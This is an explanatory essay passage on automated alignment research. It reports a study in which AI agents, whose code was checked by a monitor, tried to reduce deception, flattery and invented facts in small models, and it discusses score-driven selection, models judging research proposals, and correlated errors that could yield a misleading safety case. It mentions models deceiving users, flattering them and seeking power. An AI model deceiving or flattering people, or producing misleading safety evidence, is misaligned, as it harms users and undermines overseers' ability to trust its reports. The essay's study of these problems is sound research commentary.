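AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents worked on each fault. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see each other's results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

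The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes the corresponding root, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero overall. The variety of benchmarks mattered because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalise.

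According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human method for all seven, after about six hours on average. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault. The highest of that many noisy scores is also partly due to luck.

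An agent doesn't need good judgement to succeed under these conditions, because it can use the scores to decide which methods to keep. Even if only one proposal in a hundred works, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 150 independent attempts will work, and each failure takes half an hour of computing.

Someone choosing between research projects before they are run has no such score. In TASTE, the test in which models judged safety proposals, even the best model fell well short of the estimated human score. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs of proposals, guessing would often give a result five points above or below 50%, so the lower scores don't prove that models have become worse, but they do suggest that this skill isn't improving along with the others. A model did choose experiments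 more efficiently than the experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, but those tasks had numerical scores.

Agents also have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues called an earlier version of their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the result better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

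Work without a clear score carries a further risk. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research could produce a badly misleading safety case even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Copies of the same model share weights and training data, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. If their errors all come from one shared assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is 10%.

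### Producing more and understanding less

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Scientists may overestimate how well they understand a mechanism because a tool predicts its behaviour accurately, much as people overestimate how well they understand zips and flush toilets. They may also believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tools can test.

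Early experience with automated research gives this some support. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, described in dense jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed a wrong impression, though three cases are too few to show how common the problem is.

The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues also explored less widely than the number of methods suggests. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. The agents found more unusual methods when the researchers accepted only those that another model rated as sufficiently novel. In open-ended audits, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on flattery.

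The agents' short papers describe what each agent tried and why it expected the method to work. But a method gets the same score even if that reason is false, and batch normalisation scored well for years with a false explanation. Checking the reason would take an experiment like Santurkar's noise test, which wasn't meant to produce a better network. Agents could run many such experiments if someone rewarded them for correct explanations. Nanda's team suggests measuring correctness by deriving a new prediction from an explanation, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model deceiving its user, and then testing it.
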